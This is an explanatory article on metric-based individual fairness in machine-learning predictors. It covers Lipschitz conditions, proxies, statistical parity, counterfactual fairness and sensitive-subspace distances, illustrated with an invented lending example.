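# Metric-based individual fairness in regression and classification

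## Background: predictions, sensitive attributes and distances between people

Metric-based individual fairness is a way of judging and constraining automated predictions about people. It requires a predictor to give close predictions to any two people who are close under a chosen measure of distance. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formalized the idea in *Fairness Through Awareness*, with online credit card offers as their main example. Most other fairness conditions compare groups, for instance the shares of men and women who get a loan, and don't need a distance between people. Individual fairness needs one because the distance defines who counts as similar for the task at hand. A lender and a hospital may well need different distances.

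### Features and predictors

A prediction about a person starts from a description made up of features, such as income, years in the current job and the number of late payments. A person's features, written as numbers in a fixed order, form a vector x. A predictor is a rule f that turns x into a prediction f(x), and the feature space is the set of all vectors x that the predictor can receive. In regression the prediction is a number, such as a credit score or an expected income. In classification it is a class, such as "accept" or "refuse", or the probability of a class.

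Take an invented lender that scores applicants on two features, income and an index of how well-off their neighbourhood is. The lender standardises both: it subtracts the average over all applicants and divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A value of 0 is then average, and a value of 1 lies one standard deviation above average. The score is

score = 1 × income + 0.5 × neighbourhood,

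and a higher score brings better terms. Three applicants, also invented, come out as follows.

| Applicant | Income | Neighbourhood index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

So far this is regression. If the lender accepts everyone who scores above 2.25, it has a classifier, which accepts B and refuses A and C. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes solving a regression problem and then applying a threshold as a common way to build a classifier. The chapter also describes the ideal predictor if only accuracy matters. Let Y be 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The rule with the smallest average squared error is r(x) = E[Y | X = x], the share of people with features x who repay. If wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing are equally bad, the most accurate classifier accepts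 whenever r(x) exceeds 1/2. If one error is worse than the other, the threshold moves. Data rarely contain enough people with exactly the same features to calculate r(x) directly, so learning methods approximate it.

Accuracy in this sense is an average over a population, so it does not limit how differently a predictor may treat two particular applicants. Maximising accuracy also favours any feature that improves it, whatever that feature represents.

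### Sensitive attributes and their proxies

A sensitive attribute is a trait that should not affect the prediction, or should affect it only to a specified degree. It can be categorical, such as gender or ethnicity, or continuous, such as age.

The obvious remedy is to delete the column that holds the attribute, and US lenders have a legal reason to do so. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids pricing by gender even where gender would help to predict default. On the mainstream reading, a lender who leaves the column out avoids "disparate treatment", which is direct classification by a protected trait. A second doctrine, "disparate impact", covers policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, whatever columns they use. That doctrine is now in dispute. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending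 Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the federal consumer finance regulator has dropped it from its lending rules and that two organisations sued over the change in October 2026.

Deleting a sensitive attribute often fails to remove the information it carries, because other features can act as proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. Even weak proxies can be informative in combination. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One visit reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such signals, which together reveal much more. Suppose that two groups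 are equally large and that each feature follows a bell curve whose centre differs between the groups by 0.2 standard deviations. The best guess of a person's group is right about 54% of the time with one feature and about 84% of the time with a hundred independent features.

If someone deletes a sensitive column that a predictor used, retraining can still produce nearly the same function from other features that carry much of the same information. Computer scientists call this overlap a redundant encoding of the attribute.

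Gillis took mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, removed one protected characteristic at a time, and tried to predict it from the remaining variables. Gillis measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group in question gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.90 for marital status and 0.84 for age, although the data recorded age only as above or below the local median. Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound, because the dataset holds mostly traditional lending variables and modern lenders have richer data.

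The strength of proxies varies a good deal between datasets. Ceccon and colleagues ran the same kind of test on several standard research datasets. They could infer gender with an AUC of 0.93 in Adult, a dataset for predicting income. The AUC was 0.79 for being over 25 in a German credit dataset, and 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, a dataset for predicting employment.

A predictor may not use an attribute even when it is recoverable. Stronger evidence of use comes from a further experiment by Ceccon and colleagues, in which predictors picked up a prejudice against women without receiving a column for gender. The researchers changed a share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes in the training data to unfavourable ones, to imitate prejudiced record-keeping. They then trained the predictors and tested them on unaltered data. They measured the gap between the groups in the true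 positive rate, the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the predictor correctly identifies. In Adult, where the proxies for gender are strong, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when they altered a fifth of women's favourable outcomes, and to 0.55 when they altered all of them. In Folktables, where the proxies are weaker, the gap stayed at 0.05 after the first change and reached only 0.09 after the second. The datasets also differ in other ways, but the pattern held within each one. As the researchers removed the features most correlated with the sensitive attribute, the altered records widened the gap less.

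Deleting the proxies as well usually removes legitimate information. Income, for example, correlates with gender in many countries, but a lender can hardly lend without looking at it. Proxies are also hard to list, since Gillis finds that an algorithm can recover a protected characteristic better from combinations of variables than from classic proxies such as zip codes.

The neighbourhood index in the lending example is a feature of this mixed kind. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as its example of a feature that can encode sensitive information. Lending has a long history of using location this way, as in redlining, where lenders refused or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or people of color. The weight of 0.5 on the index might reflect a real difference in repayment, bring a sensitive attribute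 into the score, or quite possibly do both.

### Statistical parity

If inspecting the inputs is not enough, one can inspect the predictions. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a classifier that accepts or refuses, this means equal acceptance rates:

P(accept | group 1) = P(accept | group 2).

In regression, demographic parity requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, require that for every number t, the share of people who score at or below t is the same in both groups. A lender who applies any single cut-off to everyone will then accept the same share of each group. Exact equality is seldom practical, so many versions allow a small difference ε.

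Feng and colleagues also derive the predictor that satisfies parity with the smallest loss of accuracy. For squared error, they recover a known solution based on ranks. Each person is ranked within their own group by their best unconstrained prediction. Their fair prediction is the average of the unconstrained predictions at that rank in each group, weighted by group size. If two groups are equally large and their median predictions are 1 and 2, the median person in either group receives 1.5. This gives the groups exactly the same distribution of predictions, but two people who both started with a prediction of 1.5 may hold different ranks in their respective groups and so receive different fair predictions.

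The definition has to be adapted for a continuous attribute, because there are no groups to compare. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the usual parity measures do not apply there, and *FairReweighing* (2025) makes the same point about common measures for regression, with age and income as examples. Cutting age into bands restores the groups, but a split at 25, as in the German credit data, puts a 26-year-old in the same group as a 70-year-old and in a different group from a 25-year-old. Other methods keep the attribute continuous. One method, described in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026), limits the share of the variation in predictions that numeric sensitive attributes can explain.

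Even where parity is easy to define and holds exactly, a group can still be mistreated. *Classification* describes a company that selects applicants carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 20 of them qualified, and the company hires 20 from each. It interviews the first group properly and hires the 20 qualified applicants. It picks from the second group at random, so on average only 4 of the 20 it hires are qualified. Parity holds because the acceptance rate is 20% in both groups, yet about 16 qualified people in the second group are rejected while unqualified people are hired. The hires from the second group will then perform worse, which will seem to justify hiring fewer people from that group. Dwork and colleagues include a deliberate version of this among their objections to parity and call it a self-fulfilling prophecy.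 It can also happen without malice, since a company that has mostly hired from one group may be better at judging applicants from that group.

A qualified applicant in the second group had very different chances from an equally qualified applicant in the other group. This problem is visible only when one compares people, so a condition that rules it out has to refer to how alike two applicants are.

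### Metrics, pseudometrics and Lipschitz functions

Mathematicians call a distance a metric if it is never negative, is the same in both directions, is zero only between a point and itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The straight-line distance between two places on a map is a metric.

A pseudometric relaxes one of these requirements: two different points may lie at distance zero. Difference in altitude is a pseudometric on towns, since two towns a thousand kilometres apart can both stand at 300 metres. Most distances in the literature on individual fairness are pseudometrics, because researchers often want to count two people as the same for the purpose at hand even though their features differ. Dwork and colleagues require even less in their basic definition, where the distance need only be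 non-negative, symmetric and zero between a person and themselves. They assume the triangle inequality only for particular theorems.

A function is Lipschitz when its output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between its inputs. In symbols, there is a number L, the Lipschitz constant, such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair x and x′.

A taxi fare of 2 euros per kilometre is Lipschitz with L = 2, because trips that differ by 3 kilometres differ by 6 euros in fare. A fare that jumped by 20 euros at the tenth kilometre would not be Lipschitz for any L, because trips just short of and just past that mark are almost the same length but differ by about 20 euros. The lender's cut-off at 2.25 has the same kind of jump.

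Whether the gap between two predictions is within such a limit depends on d as well as on L. The familiar choice for d is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points in feature space. Applicant B's income is 0.6 higher than applicant A's and B's neighbourhood index is 0.8 higher, so the distance between them is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. Applicant C's income is 0.8 higher than A's and C's neighbourhood index is 0.6 lower, so C's distance from A is also √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.

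B and C are equally far from A in Euclidean distance, but their scores differ from A's by different amounts. B scores 1.0 more than A, of which 0.6 comes from income and 0.4 from the neighbourhood index. C scores 0.5 more than A, because the higher income adds 0.8 and the poorer neighbourhood subtracts 0.3. Euclidean distance sets the same limit on both gaps because it weights the neighbourhood index and income equally. We can use it to tell which gap is larger, but not which is unfair. That requires a distance that weights the two features differently, and choosing the weights requires a judgement about lending that cannot be derived from the geometry.

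## The definition: similar people must receive similar predictions

Once someone has chosen a similarity metric for the task, individual fairness requires the predictor to satisfy one inequality for every pair of people. Dwork and colleagues write it as

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every x and y.

Here x and y are two people (y does not stand for an outcome). The predictor M is a randomised classifier, which gives each person a probability for each possible outcome. Mx is the list of probabilities for person x, such as 70% "accept" and 30% "refuse". The lower-case d is the similarity metric, which measures how far apart two people are, and the capital D measures how far apart their lists of probabilities are. The distance between the lists must be no greater than the distance between the people.

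Probabilities matter because a strict yes-or-no rule can only switch abruptly between refusal and acceptance. If a lender is certain to accept one applicant and certain to refuse another, their treatment differs as much as possible, however alike they are. With probabilities, the chance of a loan can rise gradually with applicants' qualifications. Two applicants with equal chances may still get different answers, because the condition applies to their chances and not to the result of the random draw.

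### Two ways to compare chances

Dwork and colleagues offer two choices for D. Total variation distance adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes a and halves the sum:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

If one applicant has a 70% chance of a loan and another has 60%, the probabilities of "accept" and "refuse" each differ by 0.1, so D_tv is 0.1. With only two outcomes, total variation is the difference in acceptance probability. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so d needs a matching scale, close to 0 for similar people and close to 1 for very dissimilar ones.

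The alternative is the relative ℓ∞ distance, which looks at ratios and keeps the largest:

D∞(P, Q) = the maximum over outcomes a of log max(P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)).

Of the same two applicants, one is 1.17 times as likely as the other to be accepted, and the other is 1.33 times as likely to be refused. The distance is 0.29, the natural logarithm of the larger ratio. Under this distance, no outcome may be more than e^d times as likely for one person as for the other. The value of d no longer has to stay between 0 and 1, but values well above 1 impose only a weak limit.

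The choice between D_tv and D∞ matters most for rare outcomes. Suppose a card company shows its best offer to 1% of people like x and to 0.1% of people like y. Total variation is only 0.009, although x is ten times as likely to see the offer, while D∞ is 2.3. D∞ is never smaller than D_tv, so a classifier that meets the condition under D∞ also meets it under D_tv. The D∞ condition generalises differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a published answer can reveal about any single record in a database. In differential privacy, databases take the place of people, and d grows with the number of records in which two databases differ.

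### The form for scores

For a predictor that outputs a number, the condition becomes the Lipschitz inequality:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, with the absolute difference between two scores in place of D. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) makes the same substitution for real-valued predictions. Only the product L × d matters, so doubling L has the same effect as doubling every distance.

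The lender's score, 1 × income + 0.5 × neighbourhood, can be tested with Euclidean distance and L = 1. Applicants B and C are each at distance 1 from A, and their scores differ from A's by 1.0 and 0.5, which is within the limit. B and C are at distance 1.41 from each other, and their scores differ by 0.5. All three pairs pass, but the condition covers every pair in the feature space, including people who have not applied yet. An applicant D with income 2 and neighbourhood index 1.5 would score 2.75. D's distance from A is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, but their scores differ by 1.25. The lender's score therefore violates the condition, and would satisfy it only if L were about 1.12 or more.

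L has to be chosen before the test. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020) calls a model fair if some L greater than 0 satisfies the inequality. This definition still rules out sudden jumps in predictions across a continuous feature space, and different predictions for people at distance zero. But it rules out nothing on a finite list of people at positive distances, because one can always set L to the largest ratio of score gap to distance. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) makes this point about finite datasets, and counts a model as fair only if its constant is at most 1.

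### Choosing the best permitted predictor

Many predictors usually satisfy the condition, so something else has to select one. Dwork and colleagues use a loss function, which states how bad each outcome a would be for the decision-maker if person x received it. Writing μ_x(a) for the probability that x receives a, they pose this problem:

minimise the average over people x of Σ μ_x(a) × loss(x, a),
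subject to D(μ_x, μ_y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,
where each μ_x is a list of probabilities that add up to 1.

This is a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems efficiently. For accept-or-refuse decisions under total variation, each pair adds two limits, so that neither person's acceptance probability exceeds the other's by more than d(x, y). Under D∞ the limits are μ_x(a) ≤ e^d(x, y) × μ_y(a), which are also linear because the distances are known numbers. The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for a thousand applicants. The solution covers only the people in the program, so a lender must extrapolate from it to score newcomers.

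Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.2, and a lender expects to earn 300 euros from the stronger applicant and lose 100 on the weaker one. Without the fairness condition, the lender would accept only the stronger applicant, for an expected profit of 300 euros. The condition allows their chances of acceptance to differ by at most 0.2, so the most profitable permitted rule accepts the stronger applicant for certain and the weaker one with probability 0.8, for an expected profit of 300 − 80 = 220 euros.

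Suppose another lender uses the same metric but expects to lose 400 euros on the weaker applicant. It would lose 20 euros on average under the first lender's rule. The most profitable rule the metric allows it is to refuse the weaker applicant and accept the stronger with probability 0.2, for an average profit of 60 euros. Both lenders comply with the same metric, but the stronger applicant is certain to get a loan from the first and has a one in five chance with the second. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this kind of freedom with two advertisers who share a metric of creditworthiness, one of whom wants customers with good credit and the other customers with poor credit.

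### What can happen to a prediction afterwards

A prediction is often an input to a later decision. In the credit card example of Dwork and colleagues, an advertising network sorted visitors into 66 market segments, and the card company chose an offer based on the segment. If the network's assignments meet the condition, the company's offers do too, whatever rule the company applies to the segments. This holds for both output distances, even if the company's rule is random. A trusted data owner can therefore enforce fairness without trusting the company, provided the company has no information about the visitor other than the segment.

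The guarantee covers processing of the outcome the classifier draws, but not of the probabilities themselves. Suppose two similar applicants have acceptance probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. If a lender draws each decision at random with those probabilities, the applicants' chances of acceptance differ by 0.02, but if the lender accepts everyone above 0.5, they differ by 1. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, note that picking the most probable class is therefore incompatible with the fairness guarantee, although accuracy figures normally rely on doing so. A cut-off on a fair score, such as the lender's 2.25, is incompatible with it for the same reason.

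### Why the metric carries the moral content

The definition leads to a strong conclusion about where fairness sits. The argument has four steps.

1. The inequality contains only the predictor, the output distance and the metric. True outcomes, group membership and past injustice enter only if the metric takes them into account.
2. Given D and d, every predictor either satisfies the inequality for all pairs or breaks it for at least one. The metric therefore fixes the set of permitted predictors.
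3. The inequality does not rank the permitted predictors. The loss function chooses among them, and it usually stands for accuracy or profit.
4. If fairness requires nothing beyond the inequality, then any moral reason for permitting one predictor and forbidding another has to lie in the metric.

The first three steps follow from the definition. The fourth depends on the condition in its "if" clause, which one can reject by arguing that a fair predictor must also meet other conditions, such as some form of parity. Even then, anything the inequality itself contributes to fairness comes from the metric d.

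Critics and proponents largely agree that the definition depends on the metric, but differ over how much this matters. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that the approach replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair metric. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) concludes that the approach does not suit domains that lack a reliable and non-discriminating metric. Räz (2022) argues in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that the condition is purely formal until someone chooses the metrics, the predictor and the feature space. Dwork and colleagues treat the dependence as an advantage, because a metric can be public and open to dispute, whereas a company's predictor usually is not.

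The scale of the metric affects which predictors count as fair. If all of a metric's distances are multiplied by ten, every predictor that passed before still passes, as Yeom and Fredrikson point out for any metric that is at least as large for every pair, and many others now pass too. The two applicants at distance 0.2 move to distance 2. Since acceptance probabilities can never differ by more than 1, a lender may now accept one for certain and refuse the other. Only pairs at distance zero keep their full protection, because their distance stays at zero. The new metric still ranks pairs by similarity in the same order as the old one, so a panel that can only provide such a ranking has not settled what is fair.

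At the other extreme, if d is 0 for every pair of people, only constant predictions satisfy the inequality. A reliable borrower and a habitual defaulter must then have the same chance of a loan. Most people would call this metric wrong for lending, though it may be right for deciding who can vote. The inequality is the same in both settings, so the objection in lending is to treating all borrowers as alike.

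### Working backwards from a model to its metric

If the moral judgment lies in the choice of metric, one can also start with a finished model and look for a metric under which it is fair. Yeom and Fredrikson do this because they expect people to find it easier to judge a proposed metric than to construct one.

Every model is fair under some metric. If the distance between two people is defined as the distance between the model's outputs for them, the two sides of the inequality are equal for every pair, and reducing any distance would violate it for that pair. Yeom and Fredrikson call a metric minimal if the model is fair under it but not under any other metric in the same family whose distances are all equal or smaller. Among all possible metrics, the output-distance metric is the only minimal one, but it is useless for judging the model because it only restates the model's behaviour. For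 the lender's cut-off, it would put A and C at distance 0, since the lender refuses both, and B at distance 1 from each.

Yeom and Fredrikson therefore search a simpler family, in which each feature has a fixed weight. For a linear regression with coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on, they prove that the only minimal metric in this family multiplies the difference in each feature i by |βᵢ| and adds up the results. For the lender this gives

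d(x, x′) = 1 × |difference in income| + 0.5 × |difference in neighbourhood index|.

| Pair | Difference in income | Difference in neighbourhood | Euclidean distance | Minimal distance | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

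The minimal distance equals the gap in score when both features favour the same applicant, as with A and B. It exceeds the gap when the features favour different applicants, as with A and C, because the two effects add in the metric but offset each other in the score. Neither weight can be smaller. For example, if the weight on the neighbourhood index were 0.4, two people with equal incomes whose indices differ by 1 would be at distance 0.4, but their scores would differ by 0.5.

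The lender's critics can now dispute a specific claim, that living in a neighbourhood one standard deviation better off justifies half as much difference in treatment as earning one standard deviation more. The score is fair in this sense only if that claim is right. Someone who thinks the neighbourhood should not count at all will reject both the metric and the score, though evidence that the neighbourhood predicts repayment may lead others to accept them.

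The method is best at exposing direct use of a feature. In Yeom and Fredrikson's example, a hiring model is fair under a metric that puts applicants who differ only in race at distance zero, so one can infer that the model does not use race directly. Proxies are harder to expose, because the minimal metric copies the score's weight on the neighbourhood index, whatever that weight reflects. The minimal metric is also not easy to compute for complicated models such as neural networks.

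### How two people can prove unfairness

Most people would call the Lipschitz condition an individual condition and statistical parity a group condition, even without a definition of the difference. Ben-David and colleagues define it by the evidence that a complaint would need. They begin with a rejected university applicant who later graduates with distinction from a similar institution, which suggests that the first university made a mistake. The applicant has a stronger case that the rejection was unfair if the first university admitted a friend from the same school with lower grades, because Ben-David and colleagues hold that fairness always involves a comparison.

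They then say that a fairness condition has the k-finite evidence property if, for every unfair rule, there is a set of at most k people whose treatment alone proves the unfairness. Any other rule that treats those people the same way is also unfair, in any population that contains them. The Lipschitz condition has this property with k = 2. Under Euclidean distance with L = 1, applicants A and D are enough to prove that the lender's score is unfair, and no evidence about the lender's other customers can change that.

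Statistical parity does not have the property for any k. Suppose that a lender accepts 2 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from another. If two accepted applicants and one refused applicant join the first group, and three refused applicants join the second, both rates become 4 of 13. The original twenty people have received the same decisions, but the verdict has changed from unfair to fair. So a member of a disadvantaged group may know that the lender violates parity and still be unable to show that their own refusal was unfair. Equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, also lacks the property.

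One pair of people whose predictions violate the definition is enough to prove a predictor unfair, but proving it fair requires checking every pair. To prove unfairness in practice, a rejected loan applicant would also need the other person's features and the metric, which few lenders would hand over.

Ben-David and colleagues find another weakness in the Lipschitz condition. It identifies a pair of people who violate it, but not which of them was wronged. They think any meaningful notion of individual fairness should identify that person, for example by stating that acceptance is better than refusal. In one of their examples, a rule accepts one person out of a large set of similar people and refuses the rest, so everyone refused has a complaint. The smallest change that removes every violation is to refuse the accepted person too, which helps nobody and leaves that person worse off.

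### Versions that compare only near neighbours

Many researchers apply the condition only to people who are close to each other. In the version that Zhao and Ng describe, the inequality must hold for pairs within a radius τ (tau) of each other, and it does not directly limit more distant pairs. This reduces the number of comparisons and constrains the predictor less.

The freedom this local rule leaves the predictor depends on the gaps between people. If the distance is Euclidean and the rule holds throughout a feature space without gaps, the straight line between any two people can be divided into steps shorter than τ. The changes permitted over these steps add up to L times the whole distance, so the local rule implies the global one. In a finite dataset, a gap wider than τ may separate some people from the rest, and predictions can differ by any amount across it. With a radius of 0.9,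 none of applicants A, B and C are neighbours, so any three scores would pass. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most work focuses on improving the distance and leaves the radius under-specified or dependent on the method, which makes audit results inconsistent.

A looser form uses two thresholds: people within ε of each other must receive predictions within ε′ of each other. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) presents it alongside the Lipschitz form, but the two are not equivalent. With ε = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05, two people at distance 0.001 may receive predictions that differ by 0.05, whereas the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 allows a difference of at most 0.001.

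Zhao and Ng's own proposal compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. This gives each person a score, which helps an auditor find people who are treated differently from those similar to them. If all neighbouring pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition, the score is at most L × τ. A score within that bound does not guarantee that every pair satisfies the condition, as Zhao and Ng acknowledge, because deviations can cancel. For example, someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally weighted neighbours at 0.2 and 0.8 gets a perfect score, even though their prediction differs from each neighbour's by 0.3. A person with no neighbours also gets a perfect score, because there is nobody to compare them with.

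### Counterfactual fairness

A fairness definition can also compare a person with a hypothetical version of the same person. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires the prediction to have the same distribution in the actual world and in one where the person's sensitive attribute had been different. Everything the attribute causes changes with it. The definition therefore needs a causal model, a set of equations for how some features produce others, whereas individual fairness needs a metric.

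Their example is a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Pricing by colour alone is counterfactually unfair, because a member of that group might have bought a grey car and paid less had they belonged to another group. Whether the surcharge is individually fair depends on the metric. If distance depends on the colour of the car, the surcharge can satisfy individual fairness. If it depends on how aggressively people drive, two equally cautious drivers are at distance zero even when one has a red car and the other a grey one, so charging them different prices violates individual fairness.

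Loftus and colleagues connect the two ideas through matching, a statistical method that uses a similar real person as a stand-in for the hypothetical one. They note that matching uses only the closest pairs, whereas the Lipschitz condition covers all pairs. They add that the condition encourages different predictions for people who are far apart, but the inequality only permits such differences. Any encouragement has to come from the loss function.

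### Ignoring the sensitive column

Kusner and colleagues call leaving out the sensitive attribute "fairness through unawareness." *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) shows that individual fairness implies unawareness when the metric uses only the other features. Two people who match on all of those features are at distance zero, so they must receive the same prediction. Unawareness does not imply individual fairness, since a lender that never sees gender can still accept an applicant with an income of 1.01 and refuse one with 1.00.

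Even when the metric leaves out the sensitive attribute, the condition can hold for a decision-maker who uses that attribute and fail for one who does not. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes two start-ups that score job candidates, with the difference in aptitude-test results as the metric and sex coded as 0 or 1. The first start-up adds the code for sex to the test result and subtracts a hidden factor related to age. In this artificial case the hidden factor always equals the code for sex, so the two cancel, and candidates with equal test results have equal average scores. The condition therefore holds even though the company uses sex directly. The second start-up scores candidates only on how well they prepared, but its test gives one sex an extra point. Candidates of different sexes with equal results have therefore prepared to different degrees, and their average scores differ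 by 1, so the condition fails even though sex plays no part in the scoring. The second company would meet the condition under a metric based on preparation, but choosing that metric requires knowing how the test works.

Sometimes a good metric has to include the sensitive attribute. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* imagines a school that recruits for its maths team and knows only each student's main subject and group. Students who like maths are steered towards economics in the first group and towards engineering in the second. A metric that reflects liking for maths therefore puts economics students in the first group close to engineering students in the second. A predictor that ignores group must give all economics students one prediction and all engineering students another. Under this metric the two predictions must be nearly equal, so they barely distinguish students who like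 maths from those who don't. A predictor that uses group can favour economics students in the first group and engineering students in the second, and still treat similar students alike.

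## Building categorical and continuous sensitive attributes into the distance

A metric that omits a sensitive attribute's column still counts every difference in the attribute's proxies. If men and women in the data tend to differ in income and occupation, a man and a woman who differ only in those typical ways can be far apart, so a predictor may treat them very differently. The usual remedy is to estimate the typical differences from data and give them no weight in the distance. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2020) set out the standard construction in *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. They call two people at a small distance "comparable" rather than "similar" because the two may still differ in their sensitive attributes.

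### From an attribute to a direction

For a categorical attribute with two values, one fits a logistic regression that predicts the attribute from the other features:

P(attribute = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Here w holds one weight per feature, b is a constant, and w·x is the weighted sum of the features. The predicted probability depends on a person's features only through w·x. The vector w is called the sensitive direction because the probability rises fastest when the features move along w and stays the same when they move at right angles to it.

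An attribute with K categories needs a softmax model, which gives each category k its own weight vector a_k:

P(attribute = k | x) = exp(a_k·x + b_k) / Σ exp(a_l·x + b_l), summed over all categories l.

All K vectors a_k then count as sensitive directions. Adding the same vector to every a_k leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the set of directions. A small penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, removes this ambiguity by making the vectors add up to zero, so K categories give at most K − 1 independent directions.

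For a continuous attribute such as age, one fits a linear regression, age ≈ w·x + b, and takes the coefficient vector w as the sensitive direction. Yurochkin and colleagues remarked that an attribute without categories needs only a different regression model. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear fit in this way. One of its datasets covers 1,993 US communities, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime. The four sensitive attributes are continuous and give the percentages of Black, White, Asian and Hispanic residents. Each "individual" is a community, so the distance determines which communities should receive similar predictions.

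If the predictor also receives the sensitive column, the directions have to include that column's axis. On the Adult income dataset, Yurochkin and colleagues used three directions: the weight vector of a regression that predicts gender, and the axes of the gender and race columns. Fitting the regression requires the attribute for only a small subset of people. After that, neither training the predictor nor using it requires the attribute, which helps where privacy rules restrict its collection.

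### From directions to a distance

The next step is to stack all the directions as columns of a matrix A. Their span, meaning everything one can reach by combining them, is the sensitive subspace. If no column is a combination of the others, the matrix

S = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

removes from any vector the part that lies in the sensitive subspace and keeps the part at right angles to it. I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. If some columns are redundant, one first replaces them with perpendicular vectors of length 1 that have the same span. With these as the columns of Q, the projector is S = I − QQᵀ. The fair distance is then

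d(x, x′)² = (x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′).

This is the Euclidean distance between two people's projected features. It is a pseudometric because two people whose features differ only within the sensitive subspace are at distance zero. The Lipschitz condition requires equal predictions for them, so a fair predictor can depend on x only through the projected features Sx.

The formula is one of a family called Mahalanobis distances, in which any matrix Σ that never produces a negative squared distance can replace S. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) tests a method for estimating Σ from data. The true matrices in the test were randomly generated, each with only three directions that affect the distance. Classifiers trained to be fair under the estimated distance were also fair under the true one.

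### The lending example

The invented lender scores applicants as 1 × income + 0.5 × neighbourhood. Suppose the sensitive attribute is whether an applicant belongs to the ethnic majority, and a logistic regression predicts it with a weight of 0.6 on income and 0.8 on the neighbourhood index. An increase of one standard deviation then multiplies the odds of belonging to the majority by 1.8 for income and by 2.2 for the neighbourhood index.

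The sensitive direction v = (0.6, 0.8) already has length 1, so S = I − vvᵀ. Its first row is (0.64, −0.48) and its second is (−0.48, 0.36). With two features, the distance simplifies to

d(x, x′) = |0.8 × (difference in income) − 0.6 × (difference in neighbourhood)|.

B's income is 0.6 above A's and its neighbourhood index is 0.8 above A's, so the distance between A and B is |0.48 − 0.48| = 0. C's income is 0.8 above A's and its index is 0.6 below A's, so the distance between A and C is |0.64 + 0.36| = 1. Under Euclidean distance, B and C are equally far from A.

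The lender's score gives B 1.0 more than A. Since the two are now at distance zero, no value of L can make the score fair. The simplest repair is to project the score's own weights:

S(1, 0.5) = (0.64 − 0.24, −0.48 + 0.18) = (0.4, −0.3).

The new score is 0.4 × income − 0.3 × neighbourhood, which gives A 0.1, B 0.1 and C 0.6.

| Pair | Fair distance | Gap in old score | Gap in new score |
|---|---|---|---|
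| A and B | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Each new gap is half the fair distance, so the new score satisfies the condition with L = 0.5. The negative weight on the neighbourhood index means that if two applicants have the same income, the one in the poorer neighbourhood now scores higher. This is because the score can depend only on how high a person's income is relative to their neighbourhood.

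The old score ranked B first, but the new one puts B level with A and below C. B earns more than A, and some of that difference may be a good reason to expect repayment, but the distance discards it because a higher income together with a better neighbourhood indicates membership of the majority. Someone who considers income legitimate in its own right would need a different distance, perhaps one derived from a causal model. With only two features, removing a second independent direction would put everyone at distance zero.

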